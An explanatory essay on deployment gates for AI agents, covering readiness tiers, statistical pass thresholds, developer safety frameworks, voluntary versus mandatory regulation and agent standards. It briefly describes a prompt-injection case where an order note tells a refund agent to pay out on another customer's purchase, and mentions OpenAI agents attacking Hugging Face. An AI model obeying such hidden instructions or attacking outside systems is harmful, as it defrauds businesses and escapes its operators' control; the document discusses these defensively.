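# Deployment gates for AI agents: should they be mandatory, and who should set them?

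## What a deployment gate for an AI agent is

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools. Tools are other software that the model can operate, such as a database, a web browser or a payment service. A deployment gate is a point at which an organisation uses stated criteria to decide whether to release an agent, hold it back or send it for review. Researchers and companies have published many designs for such gates. Most are voluntary, and people disagree about whether some should become binding and who should set the terms.

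When a customer tells a retailer's customer-service agent that a parcel never arrived, the agent's model, which by itself only produces text, outputs a request in a fixed format to look up the order. Conventional software around the model runs the lookup, using whatever credentials the retailer gave it, and returns the result. The model then outputs its next request, and the loop continues until the task ends or something stops it. Because the model can reach the order database only through this software, a program can check each request before it runs, and refuse it or hold it for a person to review. Many of the controls that gates require operate at this point.

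Agents also fail differently from chatbots. *CAGE-1*, a framework for judging whether a company's agents are ready for use, points out that people can ignore or correct bad text, whereas a bad action may already have changed a record or triggered a payment (Sure, 2026).

Readiness criteria are the evidence and controls a gate requires, such as test results, logs, a named owner and a tested way to undo actions. If a criterion is a measurement, its threshold is the value it must reach for the gate to open. The developer is the company that builds the model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts an agent based on that model into use, here the retailer.

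### Tiers

Most schemes sort agents into capability tiers, defined by what an agent can do and is permitted to do. Each move to a higher tier has its own gate. Few proposals treat permission as a plain yes or no, and *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026), which also uses tiers, advises companies against doing so.

CAGE-1 has five readiness levels, numbered 0 to 4. At level 0, the agent runs in a sandbox, cut off from live systems and sensitive data. At level 1, it retrieves and summarises approved information but takes no action. At level 2, it prepares actions that a person must approve before they are carried out. At level 3, it can take limited actions within set bounds of authority, policy and monitoring. At level 4, it executes whole approved workflows while software enforces policy. The company monitors a level 4 agent continuously, keeps records detailed enough to replay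 its decisions and periodically reviews the arrangement. Sure advises most companies to begin at levels 1 and 2, and wants a formal evaluation before any high-risk deployment at level 3 or 4.

That evaluation scores the agent and its controls on twelve dimensions, including authority, tool safety, human oversight and behaviour on failure. These scores also run from 0 to 4, but they measure how firmly each control is in place. A 2 means the company has written the control down, and a 3 means software enforces it while the agent runs. Sure asks for at least a 3 on high-risk dimensions before the agent goes live.

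One of Sure's cases shows what enforcement amounts to. A finance agent receives a request to pay a vendor $75,000. Company policy demands an extra approval above $50,000, the person asking may create payments but not approve one of that size, and no approval is on file. The agent remembers paying this vendor before, which should count for nothing. It should prepare the payment, hold it so that no instruction reaches the bank, pass it to someone with authority and write a record of why it stopped. Once the approval arrives, the same request goes through. This check operates on a single action. A deployment gate sits one level up and asks whether the check exists and works before the agent gets the payment tool at all. (CAGE-1 has a single independent author, its cases are invented illustrations, and Sure states that it is not a certification.)

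A different way to build tiers starts from the person beside the agent. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, define five levels by the role that remains for the user:

- At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
- At level 2 the two collaborate, and the user can take over the agent's work at any moment.
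- At level 3 the user is a consultant: the agent plans and carries out the task and asks for direction.
- At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or when a consequential action needs a sign-off.
- At level 5 the user observes, with an emergency off-switch as the only control.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy, the extent to which developers design an agent to act without its user, as a design choice separate from capability. For example, a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can use only a calculator may run unsupervised all day. This distinction matters for gates because a high test score shows that an agent could do a job, but someone still has to decide whether to allow it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes a large enterprise's own scheme that applies the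 same distinction. Reviewers assess an agent's capability level and take it into account when deciding how much autonomy to allow, but the level alone doesn't determine their decision.

The separation is harder to maintain when measuring an agent's level. Feng and colleagues suggest running the agent on test tasks without help, then adding help round by round until it reaches a chosen success rate. The kind of help it needed determines its level. But this method mixes competence with design, because an agent that its developers designed to act alone would get a low level if it often failed.

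Levels also do not translate from one scheme to another, so a rule about "level 3 agents" would have to name its scheme. An agent that issues refunds once a clerk has approved them is at level 2 of CAGE-1 and at roughly level 4 in the Knight Institute essay. The level 4 placement is an imperfect fit because it treats the clerk as the user. The essay defines the user as whoever makes the request, which in customer service is the customer, and retailers do not want customers to approve their own refunds.

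### How a gate reaches a decision

The simplest gate compares a number with a threshold. Even this requires care with agents, because the same agent may respond differently to the same request. Suppose the retailer wants a correct refund draft at least 85% of the time, runs a test request 50 times and gets 45 correct drafts. That is 90%, but with so few runs, the agent's true success rate could still be below 85%.

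Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents after changes, deals with this by computing a range of plausible values for the true pass rate. If $k$ out of $n$ runs succeed, the lower end of the range is

$$\frac{k + z^2/2 - z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}$$

where $z$ is about 1.96 for 95% confidence; the upper end has a plus sign before the second $z$. The agent passes if the lower end reaches the threshold and fails if the upper end falls below it. Anything else is inconclusive. At 50 runs the lower end for the retailer's agent is about 79%, so the result is inconclusive. At 100 runs with the same 90% pass rate it is about 83%, still inconclusive. Only at 200 runs does it edge past 85%. More runs cost money: Bhardwaj reckons $5 to $15 for each complex run on a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), which makes 50 test scenarios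 at 100 runs apiece a bill of $25,000 to $75,000. Much of *AgentAssay* is about getting that bill down.

The gate then combines the scenarios. If any scenario fails, it blocks the release. If all pass and the tests have covered enough of what the agent can do, it deploys the agent. (If the tests use three of an agent's ten tools, tool coverage is 30%.) Everything else goes to manual review. Bhardwaj deliberately sends inconclusive results to people because teams may prefer to accept some of them under human oversight. A team can also configure its release system to treat the software's manual-review signal as only a warning. The team also picks the threshold, the tolerated error rates and the minimum coverage. It can calculate how much evidence an 85% threshold requires, but the formula can't determine whether 85% is good enough for refunds.

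Most gates look at several numbers, and then a good average can hide a fatal defect. The ProofAgent Index, which Bousetouane (2026) proposes in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, tries to prevent this. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, the company that makes the index. It scores an agent from 0 to 100 on four dimensions: behaviour under test ($E$), the quality of its instructions, tool descriptions and other context ($Q$), compliance with applicable rules ($C$), and governance ($G$), meaning whether someone owns the agent, monitors it and can roll it back. With equal weights the final score is

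$$\min\left(\sqrt[4]{E \cdot Q \cdot C \cdot G},\ \text{cap}\right)$$

The fourth root of the product is a geometric mean, which a single low score lowers more than it would an ordinary average. Even so, an agent with 95 on three dimensions and 30 on compliance has a geometric mean of 71, compared with an ordinary average of 79, and in Bousetouane's trials 65 was enough for the verdict "ready with caveats". Certain findings, such as a prohibited use, a critical safety failure, a breach in tool use or missing mandatory compliance evidence, are therefore hard blocks, and any one of them caps the final score at 64, however good the other scores are. Without a hard block the cap is 100, and a score of 85 or more earns "ready".

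The logic is sound, but Bousetouane's data do not test it. Of twelve agent configurations, six triggered a hard block, and all six already had geometric means below 57, so the cap changed no score. The paper reports that the capped index was slightly better than the uncapped one at ranking failing agents below passing ones (0.98 against 0.97, where 1 is perfect), but its table shows identical scores for both. Two other configurations, both using the weakest model, were rated "ready with caveats" and then failed a separate set of tests.

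### One agent, four gates

The retailer's agent can take on refunds in four steps, and each step changes what a sensible gate would ask for.

At first the agent only reads orders. The gate requires read-only credentials limited to the orders of the customer it is talking to, a named owner, and tests in which people pose as other customers or hide instructions in an order note. It also requires a log of every step the agent takes, which *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists first in its pre-deployment checklist because nobody can debug an agent's failures without one. The retailer can apologize for a clumsy answer, but showing one customer another's address is a different kind of failure and a natural reason to block deployment outright.

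Next, the agent drafts refunds, which a clerk reads and issues by hand. The gate now has to test the agent's judgement. The retailer can run the agent on past requests whose right answers it knows, including some where an outdated policy page contradicts the current policy, or where the agent's memory includes an exception a manager once made for another customer. A threshold of 85% may be tolerable here, since the clerk sees every draft. The gate also requires proof that the agent cannot issue refunds itself, so the agent should hold no credential that can move money.

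At the third step the agent holds the payment tool and a clerk approves each refund. An instruction telling the model to wait for approval is weak evidence that it will, because models do not always follow instructions. The gate therefore requires the payment software to refuse any call without a recorded approval for that customer and amount, and it requires tests that try to get around this check, such as by changing the amount after the clerk has approved it. The clerks need testing too, since Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping among the open problems at their approver level. A retailer could measure it by planting incorrect refunds in the queue and counting how many the clerks reject. *READY or Not* (2026) assesses the agent and its reviewers as one system, examining under what oversight, at what cost and with how much statistical support they reach a target reliability.

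Finally, the agent issues refunds on its own. If it issues a thousand a day with 98% accuracy, twenty will be wrong, and nobody will catch them before the money is sent. So the gate needs a stricter threshold, limits on each refund and on the daily total, a tested off-switch, and a record from the third step. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), agents that repair networks get more authority only after their success rate, time to resolution, rate of unnecessary or incorrect actions, and rollback frequency have all stayed within their thresholds for a minimum period. A tested way to undo actions is less useful for refunds than for networks, because undoing a refund means asking a customer to give money back, so spending limits matter more.

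Passing this last gate should not be final. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent moves up a tier, skill by skill, only with evidence of competence and a recorded human authorization, but the system moves it down automatically when quality drops. *Soei* (2026), a scheme for coding agents, grants a level once the agent's test results meet the gate's requirements. It also demotes agents automatically, for example when a model upgrade worsens their results.

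### The developer's gate and the deployer's gate

The retailer probably did not build the model. The model's developer will have had its own gate earlier, when deciding whether to release it. Because the model may end up in thousands of products, the developer cannot base that decision on how it handles refunds, and instead checks whether it has abilities that would be dangerous if many people could use them. Feng and colleagues observe that Anthropic's framework of October 2024 and Google DeepMind's of February 2025 both set their thresholds by whether a model can complete certain long tasks by itself, such as AI research.

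The deployer's gate concerns one agent with particular tools, instructions and data. Bousetouane offers some evidence that the developer's decision settles little about such an agent. In 10,000 test turns set in healthcare and finance, the strongest of three models failed 49% of the time when it had weak instructions, loosely specified tools and few safeguards. With good instructions, well-specified tools and strong safeguards, the same model failed less than 1% of the time. The company designed the tests as traps and used language models to score them, so the percentages do not predict failures in ordinary use, but the gap between them is still large for a single model.

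Changes on the developer's side can also undo what the deployer has checked. Bhardwaj opens with an agent that routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the model's provider has updated it without notice. The deployer's Monday test was accurate and now describes an agent that no longer exists. (For the same reason, the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would lapse whenever the model, the tools or the setting changed.)

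### Who decides, and how binding the decision is

Calling a gate mandatory still leaves open who writes the criteria, who sets the threshold, who checks whether the agent meets it, and what happens if it doesn't. People arguing about gates often misunderstand each other because one is talking about the criteria and another about the consequences of failing.

Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay* supplies the form of the test, and the deployer's engineers choose the threshold and run the check. A failure blocks the release unless they change the settings. Lowering the threshold from 85% to 80% would turn the inconclusive result at 100 runs into a pass, even though the agent has not changed. A standards body could instead write the criteria for refund agents, a regulator could set the tolerable error rate, an outside auditor could run the check, and a payment network could cut off retailers that fail.

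"Voluntary" and "mandatory" are the ends of a scale, with several arrangements in between.

| Form | What binds the retailer | What follows a failed or skipped gate |
|---|---|---|
| Internal policy | A decision of its own management | Whatever management chooses, including a change of policy |
| Public commitment | A promise to customers, investors or a government | Criticism and lost trust |
| Contract or insurance condition | Terms with a client, supplier or insurer | Damages, a lost contract, a refused claim |
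| Standard cited in law | A technical standard to which a statute gives legal weight | Loss of the advantage that meeting the standard brings, such as a presumption of compliance |
| Legal duty | A statute or regulation that requires the gate | A fine, an order or a lawsuit |
| Prior approval | A ban on deployment until an authority agrees | The agent may not run |

The order reflects legal force, which can differ from practical force. A retailer may worry more about a contract that lets its payment processor drop it overnight than about a statute that no agency enforces.

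Rules also differ in what they require. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), a study of fields such as food safety and industrial accidents, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer distinguished three forms. A rule can prescribe a measure, such as having a person approve every refund above $100. It can set an outcome, such as no more than two wrong refunds in a thousand, and let retailers choose how to achieve it. Or it can require a management process, in which the retailer must work out how its agent could go wrong, write a plan, test against it and keep the records. An inspector can check the $100 rule in an afternoon, but it may suit some retailers and hamper others. The outcome rule works only if someone can measure wrong refunds reliably. The process rule fits very different businesses, but a retailer can complete the required steps without seriously trying to prevent errors.

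Any of the three can appear anywhere on the scale, and published gates tend to mix them. The pass rate in *AgentAssay* is an outcome. CAGE-1 specifies particular measures, such as payment software that holds an unapproved transfer, and a process that ends in a written deployment decision. The mix affects what a legal duty would achieve. A statute could require every deployer to run a gate, document it and keep the results, but let the deployer set the threshold. A retailer could then comply with a threshold of 60%, even though the gate itself would be fully mandatory.

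## The case for gates that companies set for themselves

People who favour internal governance think the retailer should choose its own threshold, even though a law that requires a gate but allows a 60% threshold may look like it has a loophole. Many of them would also let the retailer decide whether to have a gate at all.

Supporters of company-set gates first argue that companies know more than regulators about the agents they build and use. A retailer knows what a wrong refund costs, which frauds its customers attempt and how carefully its clerks check an agent's drafts. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 white paper from OpenAI, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues observe that the deployer may have "more domain-specific knowledge than the model developer or even the user". A regulator is further from the deployment than any of them. The developer also knows the model better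 than outsiders do.

Agents' uses also vary widely. *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Capgemini, points out that the same agent carries very different risks depending on whether it can send messages outside the company, change records, export data or move money. The 85% threshold that is too low for unsupervised refunds may be needlessly high for an agent that suggests product tags to an editor, so a single legal threshold would be wrong for at least one of them.

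Companies can also change their own rules quickly. OpenAI rewrote its internal rules for training and testing within weeks of an attack by its own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated monitoring had previously concentrated on the work the company considered riskiest. OpenAI now requires it whenever a model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model, uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. If the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use. A legislature would have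 taken far longer to write such a rule. However, the old criteria had left some tool-using runs unmonitored, and a company could loosen its rules just as quickly.

The last argument is that early rules may fix poor tests in place. Shavit and colleagues propose seven practices, including human approval for some actions and a reliable way to interrupt an agent, and attach to each the open questions that people would have to settle before codifying it. OpenAI's own rules illustrate the danger. When it revised its framework for dangerous capabilities in April 2025, it dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels because they had played no operational part, and it stopped treating persuasion as a category. A statute that had copied the earlier version would have kept both. (Someone worried about AI persuasion might count that as a point for the statute.)

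These arguments support letting companies decide what their gates require more than they support letting companies go without one. If uses differ, one answer is separate rules for each sector, which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, favours, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. A law that prescribes a particular test dates quickly, but a lawyer's analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing would age considerably better.

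### How a developer's own gate works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability if it could plausibly lead to such harm, tests can measure it, the danger is new compared with existing tools, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories of capability meet these criteria, and each has two thresholds.

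| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
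| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by sustaining five times the 2024 pace of progress for several months |

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and checks the scores against warning levels it chose in advance. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available, to learn what a determined attacker could extract. It still treats the result as a lower bound, since better techniques may appear later. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or order a deeper investigation, such as staged attacks by experts or laboratory studies.

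If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works and the risk that remains. The report must treat malicious users separately from misaligned models, which cause harm on their own initiative. OpenAI might address the risk from malicious users by arguing that the model refuses dangerous requests, that monitors catch misuse in time, or that only trusted customers have access. It might address misalignment by arguing that the model can't complete harmful tasks alone, or that its permissions prevent it from doing harm. The panel makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

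OpenAI's framework requires the safeguards to be in place before deployment at the High level. At the Critical level it also requires them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated GPT-6 Astra the company's first Critical model, in cybersecurity, on 1 September. Two days later OpenAI released it broadly with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, as its *Safety overview* (2026) describes. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which had the same rating, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI released two models with the same rating very differently, so the release decision depends mostly on the judgement about safeguards.

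That judgement has no numerical threshold. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is very unclear what level of assurance would suffice against misuse. OpenAI has since added detail around the gate. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes controls at three stages: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release. Four outside organisations began assessments inside the company in the same month, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI (2026) also connected the gate to the law in a separate document published in May, which matches its practices to Californian and European requirements and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of those practices.

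Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to work similarly. It tied capability thresholds to required safeguards, and Anthropic pledged to pause development if it could not provide them. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, is a comprehensive rewrite centred on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models. Semafor reported that month that the new version drops the pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

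OpenAI's framework has a milder clause of this kind. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The reason for both provisions is that a developer that holds back alone may lose business without making anyone safer. But they make each company's gate depend partly on its least careful competitor, and no company can fix that by improving its own policy.

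### A deployer's gate, step by step

The retailer could use the World Economic Forum's Agent Capability and Authorization Profile for its refund agent. The profile is a written authorization for one agent system in one workflow. The company completes its seven sections over three phases. Each phase ends in a gate, and a team that doesn't meet the criteria repeats the earlier steps.

In the design phase, the retailer first sets out the agent's mission and limits in section A. The agent might handle refunds for missing parcels, leave warranty claims alone and transfer customers to a person if they threaten legal action. The retailer also names a deployment owner, who answers for the results. In section B, it maps the workflow, the systems and data involved, the countries whose laws apply, and whether the agent will deal with other companies' systems. In section C, it sorts actions into permitted,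 conditional and prohibited. Reading an order could be permitted, issuing a refund could require a clerk's approval, and changing a customer's bank details could be prohibited. The retailer also lists every action with legal, financial or similarly serious consequences in a register, which records whether the company can reverse the action, who must approve it and where to escalate problems.

Section D pairs each of these limits with a technical control. The Forum does not accept supervision by another AI system as the only safeguard for a critical limit. The retailer then assigns the deployment a risk tier, and section E sets out the tests and thresholds for that tier and the evidence the agent would need before receiving more authority. Section G names the people who will have to sign. The phase ends when the deployment owner and a risk owner, who accepts the risk on the company's behalf,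 both approve the draft.

The second phase turns the draft into a working system. Engineers build the controls, check that nothing can bypass them in normal operation, and practise pausing the agent and revoking its access. They test the agent in a sandbox that mirrors the live system but prevents irreversible actions, and expose it to incomplete information, broken tools and simulated attacks. The results must be repeatable and come from the exact configuration that will go live. The retailer then turns on monitoring, sets up an incident procedure and records the starting version (section F). Once the people in section G have signed, the agent starts work with conservative limits.

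In the third phase, the agent is live. For any consequential refund, the retailer must be able to tell from its logs what information the agent used, which tools it called, who approved the payment and what happened next. The retailer also repeats the tests at set intervals. It must review the authorization again if the agent gets a new tool, a new country or a higher refund limit, and any increase in authority requires new evidence and new signatures. When the retailer retires the agent, it removes the agent's credentials and gives the work to a person or a successor system.

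One rule covers agents that call other agents. If the refund agent calls a payments agent, the payments agent may do only what both have permission to do. Otherwise an agent with few permissions could get around its limits by calling one with more.

The profile is a good argument for internal gates, since almost everything in it depends on facts that only the retailer has. Its weakness is that the Forum requires a threshold for each risk tier but supplies no figures, so the retailer chooses its own tier, sets its own threshold and approves its own release. The playbook draws on working groups, workshops and interviews with practitioners. It lists faster deployment and lower risk as intended outcomes, but does not compare companies with and without the profile.

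### The voluntary approach in Washington

The US government has so far built on the developers' gates without making them compulsory. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for developers. The process includes a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates a model a "covered frontier model". Through the framework, developers can find out whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government and the developer choose together.

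The order also states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines before sale. The order's wording rules that out. The NSA can decide that a model is over the threshold, but the order gives it no power to stop the release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the arrangement voluntary in form but stresses how much machinery it creates. A later government could use that machinery to impose mandatory requirements. A bill from November 2026 would do so by making NSA review mandatory for covered models, MeriTalk reports.

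Secrecy is hard to reconcile with the argument from knowledge, because a developer can't design towards a threshold that it isn't allowed to see. In August the White House met the leading AI companies about the rules for frontier models, and Nolan (2026) reported discontent among smaller developers in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Mondaq's analysis sets out its four layers:

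- Each company runs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An external auditor or evaluator tests the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure that the company acts on them.

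The accord creates no penalty and puts no agency in charge. It doesn't specify how auditors should test or who qualifies as an auditor. It also lacks the central part of a deployment gate, because it doesn't say what result should stop a release or what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. It covers only companies that develop frontier models, so the retailer has promised nothing. It does say that writing the steps into law may make sense over time.

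### What holds a company to its promise

Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that a promise can have legal consequences even if no statute required the company to make it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that public commitments let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, punish developers that break them. The FTC's power comes from a general ban on deceptive business practices. If a company falsely tells customers that an outside auditor tests its controls, the FTC can treat the statement as deception without a law about AI.

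This works best for specific promises. Investigators can establish whether an audit took place, but they would struggle to prove that controls were not "robust", and Cato asks who would decide that. The ban also applies to differences between what a company says and what it does, so a company can reduce its exposure by promising less. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. It instead seeks an order, and breaching that order would bring a fine. Cato also worries that officials have wide latitude to punish a company with little justification, because the accord doesn't limit what the government may do to one that falls short.

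Courts provide a second route. Someone who sues for negligence must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and Cato suggests that courts could come to treat the accord's practices as the customary standard. That standard could eventually apply to developers that never signed the accord. Shavit and colleagues hope that agreed practices for agents will inform courts in the same way. But such a standard takes years of cases to form, so this route loses some of the speed that made voluntary rules attractive.

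Reputation acts faster, but only if customers find out. A retailer whose agent sends one customer's address to another will probably lose business. But customers can't react to an audit they never see, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

Steven Shavell's 1984 article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* gives the standard economic account of how far the threat of lawsuits can replace rules. Liability has the advantage when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, as defenders of internal gates claim. It also saves money, because courts act only after harm occurs. But it gives companies too little incentive to take care when the harm exceeds what they can pay or when they are likely to escape a suit.

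A simple inequality captures the reasoning. Suppose that a precaution costs $c$ and lowers the probability of a harm $H$ by $d$. It is worth taking if $c < dH$. A company with assets $A$, whose victims sue and win with probability $q$, saves money by taking it only if

$$c < q\,d\,\min(H, A)$$

A hypothetical start-up has $10 million in assets and an agent with a 1% chance of causing $100 million in damage. A $200,000 safeguard would halve that chance, preventing $500,000 of expected harm, so it is well worth having. But the start-up can't lose more than its $10 million, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected losses by only $50,000, even if every victim sues and wins. On these figures, it would do better to skip the safeguard. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap between the harm prevented and the start-up's savings, but it would require a law.

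The harms covered by OpenAI's framework start at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of casualties, more than almost any company could pay for. This weakens the argument that liability will keep developers' internal gates strict, because fear of lawsuits gives companies the least reason to be strict about harms this large, which are the ones the gates exist to prevent.

Harm caused by agents is also hard to trace. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Each party can blame the others, since the developer could have built a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have bought the ingredients himself, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent.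 A victim of a cyberattack may not even learn which model the attacker used. The logs in the Forum's profile would help, but the company keeps them, and a victim may have to sue to see them.

Other suits are never filed because each person's loss is too small to justify the trouble. If the retailer's agent wrongly refuses an $8 refund to 50,000 people, they lose $400,000 in total, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $8. A class action can pool the claims, unless the terms of sale rule it out.

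The threat of a lawsuit is therefore a fair substitute for a rule when the retailer's error is large, visible and within its means to cover, such as a $75,000 payment to the wrong supplier. It gives much less protection to customers who each lose a few dollars. They depend mostly on whether the retailer's own gate counts wrongly refused refunds as failures, and a retailer that measures only overpayments would miss those refusals.

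## The case for industry standards and certification

If the retailer alone decides what its gate measures, it can leave wrongly refused refunds out of the count. A shared standard, meaning a written set of requirements that companies adopt by choice, could prevent that without a law. Retailers, payment companies and consumer groups could agree that a wrongful refusal is an error, just as an overpayment is. An agent that saved money by wrongly refusing refunds would then no longer look accurate. Certification means that another body has confirmed that a company or product meets the standard.

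### What companies save by sharing

Few deployers have seen enough agent failures to write good tests on their own. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and standards, published a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves to other software. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. A retailer designing its own gate could not collect that much advice.

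Companies can also pool data on their failures. An opinion article in Observer describes ORX, an association through which financial firms have shared anonymised records of losses since 2002, using common definitions. ORX's banking database now holds more than a million events. The article recommends the same for agents, because companies don't yet agree on what counts as an AI incident.

Sharing assessments also removes repeated work. If twenty retailers each assess the same five refund agents, they run 100 assessments. If they all accept a common certificate, five audits cover most of the work, and each retailer checks only its own settings and connections. The audit firm Schellman (2026) complains that one-off assessments are slowing purchases, though it has an interest in saying so because it sells the alternative. Common tests also make results comparable. If one agent passes 90% of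 its vendor's tests and another passes 85% of a different vendor's, buyers can't tell which is better, because the first vendor may have picked easier cases.

Standards cross borders more easily than statutes. Lovable, a Swedish company whose agent writes software, holds a certificate under AIUC-1, an American standard for agents, and the certificate comes with insurance through Lloyd's of London, as Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*. The British standards body BSI audits companies' operational controls for the same scheme, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. No parliament had to approve any of this. (Standards can be slow too, and the European ones meant to support the EU's AI Act are late.)

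### From principles to tests

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 with three pillars (*AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). Under the first, NIST convenes companies, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can build on. The second supports open protocols, the shared formats in which agents exchange requests with tools and with each other. The third funds research on how an agent proves its identity and how to test its security. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* justifies the initiative by saying that companies may otherwise face a fragmented market and adopt agents more slowly.

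So far NIST has done the most work on identity and permission. In its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), it asked how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles that drew on the responses. According to Biometric Update's summary, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. People should step in when the stakes are higher, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

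Some attacks call for several of these principles at once. Suppose a customer hides an instruction in an order note, telling the refund agent to pay out on someone else's purchase. The customer has no right to that refund, but the agent can issue refunds, so the attack borrows the agent's authority. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. NIST's answer combines four measures:

- Delegation: the agent's credential records which customer it is acting for.
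- Least privilege: the credential covers only that customer's orders.
- Policy separation: the refund rules sit outside the model, where the hidden text can't change them.
- Deterministic access decisions: the payment software applies fixed rules and gives the same answer every time.

NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle, but it points to parts that already exist, such as credentials that cover a narrow task and work only with a named service. A practice guide with example systems will follow. In the same month, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, added ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents break the limits their operators set. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents. One resembles a gate, since the organisation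 verifies and strengthens its containment before the agent resumes work.

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which is also voluntary. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access and powers before deployment, set checkpoints at which a person must approve an action, test agents and apply technical controls, and inform and train users. The framework covers most of what a deployer's gate needs, but it does not set the conditions for passing.

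Companies can obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews through which a company governs its AI. A certifier would check that the retailer has a process for assessing its refund agent and follows it, but wouldn't test any refunds. The certificate is also issued to the company, so it can remain valid if the company replaces an agent with a much worse one.

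AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), certifies the agent. Stan counts 51 requirements under six principles, which the consultancy CompliancePoint lists in *What is AIUC-1*. The retailer would have to keep different customers' data apart, prevent tool calls beyond the agent's authority, test the agent before deployment and keep logs. It would also have to name who approves each kind of change and plan for errors that cost customers money. An internal agent with little access to data faces fewer requirements than one that serves customers.

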